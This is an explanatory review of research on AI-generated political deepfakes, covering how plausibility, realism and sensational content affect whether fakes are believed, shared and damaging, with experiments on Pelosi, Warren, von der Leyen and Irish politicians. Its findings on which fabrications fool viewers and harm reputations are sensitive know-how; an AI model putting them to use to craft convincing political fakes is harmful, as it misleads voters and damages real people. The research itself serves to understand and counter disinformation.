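# Plausible and Sensational Political Fabrications: Which Are Believed, Shared and Persuasive

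## What plausible, mundane and sensational mean

Synthetic political media are texts, images, audio recordings and videos about politics that were generated or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this material is harmless, such as campaign art, jokes and satire that nobody would mistake for news. Some of it shows a real politician saying or doing something that never happened, and these fabrications vary widely. One video might show a finance minister announcing a tax rate two points higher than the real one, while another might show the same minister snorting cocaine in a church. People may be more likely to believe one of these videos but change their opinions more because of the other, and they may share either.

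Knowing what each kind of fake does helps people decide which to respond to, since nobody can respond to all of them. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran detection software over 187,778 image posts from the week around Canada's federal election, and it flagged about 11,000 as AI-made. Fact-checkers can examine only a few of those, and platforms have to choose which to label. Companies that run AI generators also have to choose which requests their systems refuse, and a broad rule blocks satire and legitimate campaign work too. If the tax video does its harm by fooling people and the cocaine video does harm without fooling anyone, an "AI-generated" label or a provenance mark (a watermark or signed record of a file's origin) might help a lot against the tax video and very little against the cocaine video.

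### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video in which a real person, recognizable by face, body or voice, appears to say or do something they did not. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material made with face-swapping software. Researchers have not agreed on its meaning since. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed 826 papers with the help of a language model and found an explicit or implied definition in 659. Of these, 94.7% treated deepfakes as deceptive, and only 16.7% discussed uses without deceptive intent. Some definitions require realism. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tests detection tools on political deepfakes from social media, defines deepfakes as media that "appear highly realistic", although its examples include cartoonish memes of politicians.

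Both habits make it harder to compare kinds of fake. If a deepfake must look real and be meant to deceive, the definition excludes crude pictures and obvious jokes before anyone has measured their effects. It is better to set no condition on intent or quality, and to treat both as things that vary.

A cheapfake is a misleading clip made with ordinary editing, such as cutting or slowing, and no AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* and also applied it to lookalikes and to real footage with a false description. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) treats falsely described footage as a separate category, decontextualization, and compares it with cheapfakes and deepfakes in an experiment with 802 Austrians. The experiment used an interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, spoke about Christian values.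 Every manipulated version supported the false claim that she chiefly welcomes Christian refugees. One group saw the untouched clip under a false caption, another saw a cheapfake with audio from her other interviews cut in, and a third saw a deepfake in which a voice imitator stated the claim outright and an app adjusted the lip movements to match.

These versions use different techniques to present the same story. Comparing deepfakes with cheapfakes therefore reveals little about whether a believable story works better than an outrageous one, because either kind of story can be presented with either technique.

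### Three properties that vary separately

Plausibility is how well the fabricated content fits what the audience already believes about the person and the world. Realism is how authentic the image or sound seems, whatever its content. Sensational content depicts something shocking, scandalous or bizarre, while mundane content depicts something ordinary.

How realistic an image looks is easily confused with how likely the event it shows is. A picture that could pass for a press photograph may show a likely event or a ridiculous one. Livernoche and colleagues sorted the images that their software flagged into seven categories by apparent purpose, including defamation, propaganda and benign satire. Their "Fabricated" category covers images that mimic realistic photographs or news, which is a judgement about looks, but they cite the images' "plausibility" when explaining why they are risky.

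Researchers who study fiction drew the distinction earlier. Cho, Shen and Wilson (2014), in *Perceived Realism*, analysed people's responses to messages on three topics and found that the sense of realism had several dimensions, including plausibility and perceptual quality. They use "realism" for all of these dimensions. The narrower sense above is closest to their perceptual quality.

An invented politician makes the separation easier to see. Suppose that Senator Ruth Calder has defended crop subsidies for twenty years, and that reporters have often written about her drinking. Someone makes four fakes of her:

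| Fake | Plausibility | Realism | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A convincing phone video of Calder, drunk, screaming at a waiter | High | High | Sensational |
| A clean video of Calder reading out a pledge to abolish crop subsidies | Low | High | Mundane |
| A smeared image of Calder, with an extra finger, shaking hands at the state fair | High | Low | Mundane |
| A flawless video of Calder leading a séance on the Senate floor | Low | High | Sensational |

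The waiter video is scandalous, but people who know the senator's reputation could easily believe it. The subsidy pledge would bore most viewers, but a farmer who has voted for Calder five times would probably suspect a trick. The séance is both more shocking and less plausible than a small policy lie, so if viewers reacted differently to the two, it would be unclear which difference was responsible.

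Some of these combinations appear in real experiments. *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) tested scandals about Irish politicians that an undergraduate had fabricated with publicly available tools. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the researchers designed the stories to be plausible but damaging, which makes them similar to the waiter video.

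In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) report showing Americans three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi in July 2022, when she was the Democratic Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In the plausible clip, Pelosi calls for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, which resembles things she had really said. In the two implausible clips, she either attacks her own party or praises its opponents. A visual effects specialist made all three from the same real footage and kept the background, tone and length the same, so the design isolates plausibility fairly well. It does not fully test sensationalism, because even the implausible clips show a politician giving a speech.

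Viewers, though, may not judge these properties separately. Hameleers and colleagues asked participants to write down their thoughts about the video, without mentioning authenticity. The share who mentioned artificial-looking or manipulated footage was 41.8% for the implausible clips and 15.6% for the plausible one, although the production was the same and participants had rated the clips as similar in quality. An unlikely message may lead people to look for faults in the picture. That would fit with *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), which lists perceived realism, emotional reaction and prior belief as shortcuts people use to judge images. These correspond roughly to realism, sensationalism and plausibility.

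### Plausible to whom?

Realism depends mostly on the file. Plausibility depends on both the file and the viewer, so the same clip can seem plausible to one person and absurd to another. An opponent who has always thought Senator Calder an opportunist may find the subsidy pledge entirely in character, while a loyal supporter takes offence and calls it a smear. A viewer who has never heard of Calder has no expectations for the clip to violate. Even famous politicians are unknown to some viewers. In the Austrian experiment, 132 of the 802 participants failed to identify von der Leyen as a politician.

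It is not entirely clear how much partisanship matters in practice. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 papers and found five in which political interest, ideology or views of the politician affected how people responded to deepfakes. In one, people were more likely to believe deepfake news that argued for positions they already held. In another, people who thought a politician was dangerous were less likely to believe that deepfake videos of that politician were authentic.

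Hameleers and colleagues, however, found no difference in how Democrats and Republicans classified the Pelosi videos. Weikmann and colleagues expected people with stronger anti-immigration attitudes to find the von der Leyen fakes more credible, but those people did not.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing what people believe with what they would like to be true. A Republican might enjoy hearing Pelosi praise Republicans and still know that it is out of character. Plausibility here concerns belief, and both parties hold similar beliefs about some aspects of a well-known politician.

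Whether *real* material seems plausible can also depend on the viewer's politics. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan's civil war, examines the comments on a tweet in which the politician Ardol claimed that some footage was AI-generated. He also hinted that the paramilitary commander Hmedti was dead and that somebody had imitated his voice. The study classes this as an alleged deepfake, not an actual one. Only 1.9% of commenters trusted the tweet and accepted that AI was involved. Most rejected the idea because they thought AI could not produce the insider jokes and local jargon. Across the tweets in the study, prominent reasons for distrust were the source's reputation and how well the content fit the user's own political views.

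Ching and colleagues use the term "liar's dividend", which they take from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, for any benefit a politician gains by calling authentic evidence fake.

### What "persuade" can mean

People who ask whether a fake is persuasive may have any of several effects in mind:

- Viewers rate the clip as authentic and accurate. This rating is its credibility.
- Viewers come away with a misperception, a false belief about the facts.
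- Viewers think worse of the politician shown. This is reputational damage, which some researchers call delegitimization.
- Viewers change their view of a policy.
- Viewers change their vote.
- Viewers pass the clip on, which adds to its reach, the number of people who see it.

Researchers measure credibility and misperception with different questions. Weikmann and colleagues asked how "factually correct" and "authentic" the post was, and separately whether von der Leyen favours giving preference to Christian refugees. Participants also rated her fairness, honesty, friendliness and corruptness. These measures can give different results. In this experiment, the deepfake scored lowest on credibility but still damaged her reputation.

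A low credibility score can reflect doubt that a clip is real or doubt that the speaker is sincere. In the Pelosi experiment, the most common doubt about the plausible clip, mentioned by 40.0%, was that Pelosi was insincere. Participants wrote that she seemed to be reading a script, and one thought she looked "under duress". These people distrusted Pelosi but believed the fake recording was genuine, so it would be a mistake to count them as sceptics.

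Votes are harder to measure. In their Irish experiment, Murphy and colleagues asked participants whether they remembered the invented event, liked the politician, and would vote for that person if they could. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot initiative about housing assistance, showed each person a real or AI-made video arguing for or against it, and then asked again.

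This experiment gets closer to policy views and voting than most studies do, but it measured the size of each change regardless of direction. A viewer who moved away from the video's position therefore counts the same as one it persuaded. Every participant also watched a video, so the experiment can compare AI-made videos with real ones but cannot show how much either changed people's answers beyond the change expected from asking the same question twice.

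Most researchers measure outcomes nearer the top of the list. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2023) reviews 759 studies from 2016 to mid-2022 that showed people misinformation of any kind. Of these, 78% measured belief, 18% measured attitudes and 18% measured the intention to share. Under 2% measured actual behaviour, nearly always online behaviour such as sharing or liking a post. The one exception measured how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory. No study measured voting, and fewer than 7% left any delay between the misinformation and the questions. Only nine used deepfake videos.

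Later work on deepfakes has similar gaps. None of the 22 papers that Ching and colleagues reviewed, from a search that ended in April 2024, examined voting choice or real-life behaviour, or questioned participants again later. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants to measure effects on credibility, emotions and the intention to share. Wang (2026), in *Mapping the landscape of deepfake research*, reviewed 261 studies and found that most took place in Western countries and that Africa received the least attention.

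Researchers have begun to fill some of these gaps. The Irish team questioned some of its participants again a week later, and *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports on three-wave experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. Effects on voting remain hard to measure. Voting intentions stated in a survey minutes after watching a clip are a weak guide to how people vote weeks later. Researchers cannot observe participants' votes, and planting a false scandal in a live campaign would be unethical.

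## Whether plausible fabrications are believed more

People are more likely to believe a fabricated clip when it fits what they already think of the politician in it. Two research teams compared plausible political deepfakes with far-fetched ones, and both found that people believed the plausible ones much more, although neither comparison isolates plausibility perfectly. A third team, working with more clips, found that viewers judge a political speech more by how it looks and sounds than by its words. Most of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in what each team varied.

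### Why a mismatch raises suspicion

Hameleers and colleagues explain the gap with two ideas from communication research. Truth-default theory, which Timothy Levine set out in 2014, holds that people generally accept what they see and hear unless something makes them suspicious. Suspicion can come from the message, for example when a claim is extreme or contradicts what the listener knows, or from the setting, for example when somebody asks whether the message is true. The realism heuristic, which S. Shyam Sundar described in 2008, is people's tendency to trust video more than text because it resembles the world more closely. Video also takes up attention, which leaves less for weighing the argument.

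The example of Senator Calder, the invented defender of crop subsidies, shows how the two ideas work together. Suppose a viewer scrolls past a fake video in which Calder praises a flood relief bill. Nothing in it conflicts with what the viewer knows, so the viewer thinks about flood relief and never examines Calder's lips. The same viewer then sees a fake in which Calder pledges to abolish crop subsidies. Because the pledge contradicts twenty years of speeches, the viewer starts checking whether her mouth matches the words and whether her voice sounds right. Any flaw now counts against the clip, including flaws that the flood relief video also had.

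If this account is right, people should believe plausible fakes more often than implausible ones of the same quality, notice far fewer fakes when nobody has asked them about authenticity, and find a fabricated story more believable as a video than as text. The experiments support the first two predictions well, but the third much less well.

### The Pelosi clips

Hameleers and colleagues tested the prediction about plausibility most directly. The survey company Kantar recruited 601 Americans who broadly matched the adult population, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the different Pelosi videos. They asked for written reactions without mentioning authenticity, because mentioning it might itself cause suspicion, and sorted the answers into four groups. They combined the two implausible clips because both drew similar reactions.

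| Reaction | Plausible clip | Implausible clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the video as authentic and true | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted it | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Was sure it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Other, such as insults or disagreement with the argument | 19.3% | 22.3% |

Adding the doubters to those who were sure gives 11.1% for the plausible clip and 39.2% for the implausible ones. The researchers report the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of doubt are the share of people who doubted divided by the share who did not:

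- Implausible clips: 39.2 ÷ 60.8 ≈ 0.645
- Plausible clip: 11.1 ÷ 88.9 ≈ 0.125
- Odds ratio: 0.645 ÷ 0.125 ≈ 5.16

The published odds ratio is 5.13 (95% confidence interval 3.45 to 7.63), and the small difference is due to rounding in the percentages. The odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the proportions: the proportion of people who were suspicious was about three and a half times as large, which is still a big effect for a change of script.

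The reasons people gave fit the theory well. The most common objection to the implausible clips, mentioned by 47.1%, was that the views were not Pelosi's. Only 5.8% said this of the plausible clip. One participant wrote, "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this." Complaints about artificial-looking footage were almost as common. Doubts about Pelosi's sincerity, the main complaint about the plausible clip, came up less often for the implausible ones (29.6%). These percentages probably have a different base from those in the table, because 15.6% mentioned artificial footage in the plausible clip but only 11.1% doubted or rejected that clip.

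Some people rejected an implausible clip but admired how well it was made. "That wasn't Pelosi speaking; pretty good fake, though," one wrote. Few seemed to be defending their own side. Of all responses, 36.2% contained reasoning about whether the video was accurate, and 4.1% rejected it out of dislike for Pelosi. But participants who scored higher on a scale of motivation to be accurate were no better at telling a deepfake from the authentic Pelosi video used as a control.

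More than a third of viewers still accepted an implausible clip, in which the Democratic Speaker attacked Democrats or praised Republicans. Some of them may not have been listening closely, since only about three quarters of participants could later identify what their clip had been about. Inattentive viewers would not notice that the words didn't fit the speaker, and the same must be true of many people who scroll through a feed.

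### Warren, Clinton and Trump

The other direct comparison is older. Barari, Lucas and Munger ran two survey experiments in autumn 2020 and published them in 2025 as *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. The sample was 5,724 people, representative of the United States, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from WashU, Lucas's university.

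One experiment put a fabricated scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary, into a feed of real news stories. The scandal appeared as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or an obvious comedy skit. Other participants saw a real attack ad or no fabrication at all. The deepfake and the text each deceived 42% of the people who saw them, and the audio clip deceived 44%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Warren's ratings fell among people who saw the deepfake, but not significantly more than among those who got another version of the scandal or the attack ad.

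This result fits poorly with the realism heuristic, because the video persuaded no more people than a few lines of text did. It fits truth-default theory better, since the scandal was meant to be believable. According to a draft of the paper quoted by Nieman Lab, the researchers studied earlier hot-mic scandals and Warren's own campaign videos, then wrote lines she might plausibly have said when she thought the microphone was off, so as not to provoke extreme disbelief. The draft's figures differ somewhat from the final ones (the draft has 47% for video, for example), but they include a useful baseline. In the draft, 30% of viewers thought even the skit, which openly showed an impersonator playing Warren, was more likely real than not.

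All the Warren scandals were plausible, so the comparison with implausible fakes comes from the other experiment, in which the same respondents scrolled through eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Detection was poor overall, at 55% of videos in the draft, but it varied widely. Only 21% correctly identified a short deepfake in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan during a presidential debate, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation before the election. Lucas told WashU that people find an event less credible as it becomes more controversial, which reduces its power to cause a scandal.

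Partisanship mattered most for authentic footage. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed a real recording in which Barack Obama, unaware that his microphone was live, suggested to the Russian president that they could make a deal after the election. A real clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19 was believed by 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. People misjudged real videos when the content did not fit their picture of the politician, which should make it easier for politicians to dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

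Partisans differed much less over the deepfakes in this task, possibly because the fakes had flaws that viewers of either party could see. Nieman Lab suggested that committed partisans may have misjudged real clips because, when made to choose between "real" and "fake", they judged whether the clip gave a fair picture of the politician. A Democrat might know that Trump once recommended caution and still consider the clip misleading about how he handled the pandemic.

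### Problems with these comparisons

The studies used so few fakes that one unusual clip can create most of an apparent pattern. Hameleers and colleagues used one plausible fake and two implausible ones, all of Pelosi, and relied on their own judgement of what she would say. They acknowledge that they tested only the extremes of plausibility, and that people may find it harder to spot an implausible statement from a politician who is less famous or less consistent. Barari and colleagues used six deepfakes and nine authentic videos in their detection task.

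Those six deepfakes also differed in politician, setting, style and production quality, not only in content, and the Clinton clip was short, which gave viewers less time to notice anything wrong. Nieman Lab pointed out that some of the imitation news graphics had the wrong typeface or odd spacing, so a regular viewer of the network might have spotted a fake from the graphics alone. The Pelosi experiment avoids this problem by using matched clips.

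The clips also differed in what viewers could check. Trump was still president when respondents saw him resign, so anyone who followed the news could answer correctly without considering whether resigning would be in character. Hardly anyone would remember exactly what Clinton had said about taxes in a debate four years earlier. A false resignation is implausible in the ordinary sense, because it conflicts with what people believe about the world, but many sensational fabrications concern private behaviour that the public cannot check. The 89% for the resignation clip is therefore weak evidence of how many people would reject a fake recording of a politician shouting at an aide.

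The plausible Pelosi clip, her call for unity, has a different weakness in that it is harmless. Someone fooled by it would be wrong about one recording but would have learned almost nothing false about Pelosi. There is also no obvious reason to forge such a clip, so viewers may not have wondered who made it, whereas a clip of Pelosi attacking her own party has a much clearer beneficiary. Participants rated the clips as similarly negative, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the experiment still cannot show how people would respond to a slightly false policy statement that hurt the speaker.

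The Irish experiment of Murphy and colleagues comes closer to that case, because its stories were both plausible and damaging. According to Hedrih, each of the 443 participants saw a true story about Micheál Martin, the prime minister, visiting Gaza, then a fabricated story about one of two other politicians, and then a true story about the other one. The fabrication came as text, audio or video. Afterwards, 6% of those who read the text said they remembered the invented event, compared with 14% for the audio and video deepfakes and 25% for a better-looking deepfake that the student had made with a paid service.

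These numbers support the realism heuristic a little more than the Warren experiment does, since the same story produced more false memories in a richer format. But when the researchers asked participants at the end which stories were false, 76% to 78% picked out the fabricated one. Participants were generally suspicious by then, and 33% also called a true story fake. In a repeat of the experiment a week later, 86% to 92% recognized the fabrication from the first round.

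So people do not always believe a plausible story, at least when they have just heard that something may be wrong. The paid-service deepfake reduced participants' desire to vote for Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, by 23%, and the audio version reduced it by 31%, but the fakes of the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The Irish experiment included no implausible fakes, so it cannot show whether those would have done worse.

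### The same words from a different speaker

The cleanest way to test plausibility is to keep the message the same and change only the supposed speaker. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) did this in one part of a study of AI-written text, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. They took 520 answers that panellists had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer questions from the audience. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (LLM), the question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and had it write another answer to the same question in the panellist's voice.

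In June 2024, 948 British adults rated how likely it was that the named speaker had really given each answer, which is close to a direct measure of plausibility. They believed that all the answers were genuine, and at least two people rated each one.

Participants who saw a real answer under the name and short biography of a randomly chosen wrong panellist rated it as clearly less authentic than participants who saw it under the right name. The difference was 0.39 on a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. The words were real in both cases and there was no picture or voice to examine, so only the fit between speaker and message can explain the drop. The study used 520 answers from 112 speakers, so the result does not depend on one speaker or one unusual answer.

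Participants rated the AI-written answers as more authentic than the real ones. The effect was large (0.55) when they saw one answer at a time and small (0.28) when they compared the two versions side by side. An answer generated from a single paragraph of biography apparently matched the public's idea of the speaker better than the speaker's real answer did. This is less surprising given that live panellists ramble and dodge questions, while the AI answers kept to the point.

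The model also changed some speakers' positions. The researchers examined 50 of the pairs that participants had judged to differ in content and found that the AI-written answer took a different position from the real one in 13. They estimate that about 13% of all the AI answers did so. Participants did not consistently notice, as there was no notable link between how far an answer departed from the real one and how authentic it seemed. An invented position can therefore easily pass as real if it suits the speaker's public image. However, the researchers did not tell the model which position to take, so nobody was trying to make the claims as damaging as possible. The differences were similar among participants who knew the speakers well, but were not statistically significant in this smaller group.

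### What is said and how it is said

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said, which seems to point the other way. They ran five experiments with 2,215 participants, mainly using 32 speeches by Trump and Joe Biden, 16 real and 16 fabricated. Participants received speeches as transcripts, audio, silent video or video with sound, and in most of the experiments they judged whether the speeches were fabricated.

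One experiment used voice actors for the fake speech. Another used a text-to-speech system trained on the two presidents' voices, which produced more convincing fakes. In a further experiment, the researchers did not mention authenticity. They asked participants what came to mind, much as Hameleers and colleagues did, and counted how many answers expressed suspicion.

| How participants met the speech | Correct, voice-actor fakes | Correct, text-to-speech fakes | Suspected a fake, unprompted | Suspected a real speech, unprompted |
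| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6% |

Participants who had only the transcript did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose as sound and pictures were added. In a repeat with 41,313 visitors to the project's website, the order was the same, with accuracy ranging from 43% for transcripts to 83% for video with sound.

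These results count against the realism heuristic as an account of how people judge fakes. If video made fabrications more believable, people should have done worse with video, but they did considerably better. They did trust authentic speech more on video, where they more often recognized it as real.

The results do not conflict with the Pelosi findings, because Hameleers and colleagues changed the words and kept the picture the same, while Groh and colleagues kept the words the same and changed how much people could see and hear. People's poor scores on transcripts show that these scripts contained few clues. They were ordinary, non-satirical speeches, and close reading will not expose a fabricated speech that is in character. This is roughly what truth-default theory predicts for plausible fakes. The experiment was not designed to test how people respond to outrageous words.

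The same data contain hints that content still matters at the extremes. One experiment added 12 videos that Barari and colleagues had used. Participants were right 97% of the time about the two Trump deepfakes among them, the highest score for any fake. The fake that fooled the most people was a text-to-speech clip in which Trump talks about his phenomenal respect for women, a boast much like ones he had made in public. The real clip most often mistaken for a fake was Obama's hot-mic conversation with the Russian president. These extreme cases are weak evidence, though. As a group, the deepfakes from Barari and colleagues were no easier to spot than the voice-actor speeches, at 83% for both.

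The unprompted experiment gives the clearest support for the truth default. When asked directly, participants in an earlier experiment identified 72% of the text-to-speech deepfakes. When the researchers only asked what came to mind, 32.4% of responses to videos from the same set expressed suspicion. The real gap is probably smaller, since some people surely had doubts they didn't write down. Still, the gap suggests that detection tests overstate how often people catch a fake while scrolling. It also makes the Pelosi and Clinton figures hard to compare, since only Barari and colleagues told people to look for fakes.

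### Whether this holds as fakes improve

Groh and colleagues' finding depends on people being able to see or hear the fake. Their fakes came from tools available in 2023 or earlier, and better audio alone already lowered accuracy, from 83% with voice actors to 72% with text-to-speech on otherwise identical deepfakes.

Another of their experiments suggests that a perfect picture makes a false voice more believable. The researchers replaced the voice in genuine footage of speeches with an actor's. Participants recognized the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage.

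Visible flaws also lower credibility when the message gives no cause for doubt. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed Americans an educational video about viruses, with an unknown presenter and the same script in every version. In one experiment with 365 people, they replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with AI versions. The resulting flaws made the video less credible, though viewers learned about as much from it. Simple ghosting over the picture, with no AI involved, had a similar effect on credibility. The data are from 2023, and the deepfake face was a small, low-resolution animation pasted into the frame. AI video without such flaws should not lose credibility in this way.

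More recent tests suggest that this is already happening for some kinds of video. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 viewers to judge 18 real clips and 18 AI-made ones from three generators, including Google's Veo 3. Viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognized 79% of the AI clips animated from a still image but only 43% of those made from a text prompt, so they took most of these for real footage.

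*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 16,038 generated videos and three reviewers for each. Reviewers recognized 68.6% of clips from open-source generators and 52.9% from closed-source ones. An answer of "uncertain" counted as a miss, so reviewers did not necessarily believe every clip they failed to identify. For political material, KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which almost 60% of the people who saw a deepfake said it was real, while only half of those who saw a real video recognized it as authentic.

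Most of this evidence concerns crises, nature, film scenes and historical footage, where viewers have no politician's record to compare the content with. If a video showed a well-known politician, viewers could still compare the words with what they know about that person. Hameleers and colleagues expect this to matter however good the technology becomes, because a message that clashes with what people know can make them suspicious of a flawless video.

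If that is right, better synthesis will help plausible fakes most. A viewer watching a perfect deepfake has no more evidence than someone reading the transcript, and readers of in-character transcripts scored 57% or 58%. Only outlandish clips would still arouse suspicion, so the gap between plausible and outlandish fakes would widen. The direct test of this prediction would be to use current generators to repeat the experiments that Barari and colleagues ran in 2020 and Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2022.

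Judging a recording by its content can also lead people to reject genuine ones, as a case from Sudan's civil war illustrates. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted what he said was a recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators later found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analysed the 106 most-liked comments and found that 82.1% distrusted the tweet and 9.4% trusted it, though popular comments are not a fair sample of everyone who heard the recording. Most of the distrust came from a clash between the story and the commenters' political views, so the result is less of a success for the public than it looks. Some people even thought the recording was genuine and rejected only Gould's account of it. Commenters who judge a recording by whether it fits their political views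 would have dismissed an authentic recording of the same orders just as readily, as many Democrats did with the real recording of Obama.

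## Whether a fabrication must be believed to change opinions

Most people who worry about deepfakes assume that a fake has to fool people before it can do harm. On this view, a fake clip of Senator Calder leading a séance on the Senate floor hurts her reputation only among viewers who take it for real footage, because viewers who recognize the fake learn nothing about her. Lucas reasoned this way when he argued that controversial fabrications lose their power to cause a scandal because people find them less credible.

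If a fabricated clip harms a politician only when people believe it, researchers can test three predictions. A clip that hardly anyone believes should do hardly any harm. A fact-check that makes people doubt the clip should also restore the politician's reputation. Watching the clip a second time should do more harm only if it makes the clip more convincing. Several experiments seem to contradict these predictions, though some of the conflicts disappear on closer inspection.

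### Plausible and implausible fakes of the same politician

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports the most direct comparison, by Hameleers and his colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. The experiment had 1,187 participants in the United States and the Netherlands and used deepfakes that discredited a prominent Democrat. Participants found the deepfake with a plausible message substantially more credible than those with implausible messages, but the implausible ones lowered their opinion of the politician more. The researchers conclude that a deepfake can delegitimize an established politician without being credible.

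They also gave participants a cognitive reflection test, made up of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. People who scored higher found the deepfakes less credible, and the researchers suggest that analytical thinking may make people more resilient. But if a fake can do damage without being believed, people who think carefully may judge the clip more accurately and still think worse of the politician.

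This experiment closely resembles the one with the Pelosi clips. In both, the same group compared one plausible deepfake of a Democrat with implausible ones. The 601 Americans in the Pelosi experiment probably make up about half of the 1,187 in this one. That overlap is unconfirmed, because the Pelosi paper by Hameleers and colleagues neither cites the 2024 study nor describes its participants as part of a larger sample. It is safer to treat the two papers as one body of evidence about one politician.

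The 2024 result looks like a refutation of the premise, but people who believed the clips could have produced it on their own. In the Pelosi experiment, 69.6% of viewers accepted the plausible clip and 38.5% accepted the implausible ones. Suppose that only people who accept a clip change their opinion, that each of them takes *a* points off Pelosi's rating after the plausible clip, and that each takes off *b* points after an implausible one. The average damage is then:

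- Plausible clip: 0.696 × *a*
- Implausible clips: 0.385 × *b*

The implausible clips do more damage whenever *b* is more than about 1.8 times *a* (0.696 ÷ 0.385 ≈ 1.81). That condition is easy to meet if the 2024 clips were like the Pelosi ones. The plausible Pelosi clip was harmless, so *a* would probably be close to zero, while a Speaker who turns on her own party gives her supporters an obvious reason to be angry.

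So the implausible clips may have done more damage because their content was worse. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varies plausibility and harmfulness independently. For Calder, it could compare the séance with the drunken scene involving the waiter, which are both embarrassing but not equally likely, and add two harmless fakes, one plausible and one implausible. Without such an experiment, the 2024 study is good evidence that a low average credibility score does not make a fake harmless, but much weaker evidence that people who saw through the fake changed their minds.

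### Damage from clips that viewers doubted

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Hameleers and three colleagues published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, described in Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, surveyed them, contacted them again two days later and surveyed them a last time three days after that.

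Some participants watched a genuine political address and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Pelosi sympathizing with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol and suggesting that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue about protecting Dutch traditions. The researchers wrote both fake speeches to contradict what the public knew about each politician.

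In both countries, participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Americans who saw the Pelosi clip twice thought even worse of her than those who saw it once, although they found it no more believable. The drop in opinion had mostly disappeared by the end of the week.

The politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly, partly because people who already gave Pelosi the lowest possible rating could not lower it. The result is still a little surprising, because Lucas told WashU that people are more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflects badly on their own party. If Pelosi's supporters did the same, they lost the most respect for her while being among the most likely to doubt the clip. But the drop may have come from supporters who believed the clip, since they had more to be disappointed about than other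 viewers. Petrova's account gives no separate results for people who rejected it.

The damage did not spread to the ideas in the speeches. Americans who saw the Pelosi clip did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) found something similar in an early Dutch experiment, *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* They made a 13-second video in which a leading Christian Democrat jokes about the crucifixion during a television interview ("as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it"), and showed 278 people either this video or the original interview. Those who saw the deepfake thought less of the politician, but the sample as a whole did not think less of the party. Attitudes to the party worsened only among some Christians, the group the joke was most likely to offend, and this subgroup was much smaller than the researchers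 had expected.

### The von der Leyen scores

In the von der Leyen experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, credibility, false beliefs and opinions of the politician moved in different directions. The table shows average scores for the four versions of the post, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
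| Authentic video | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Authentic video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and its overall average of 3.29 only fit 2.73, so this is probably a slip of two digits.)

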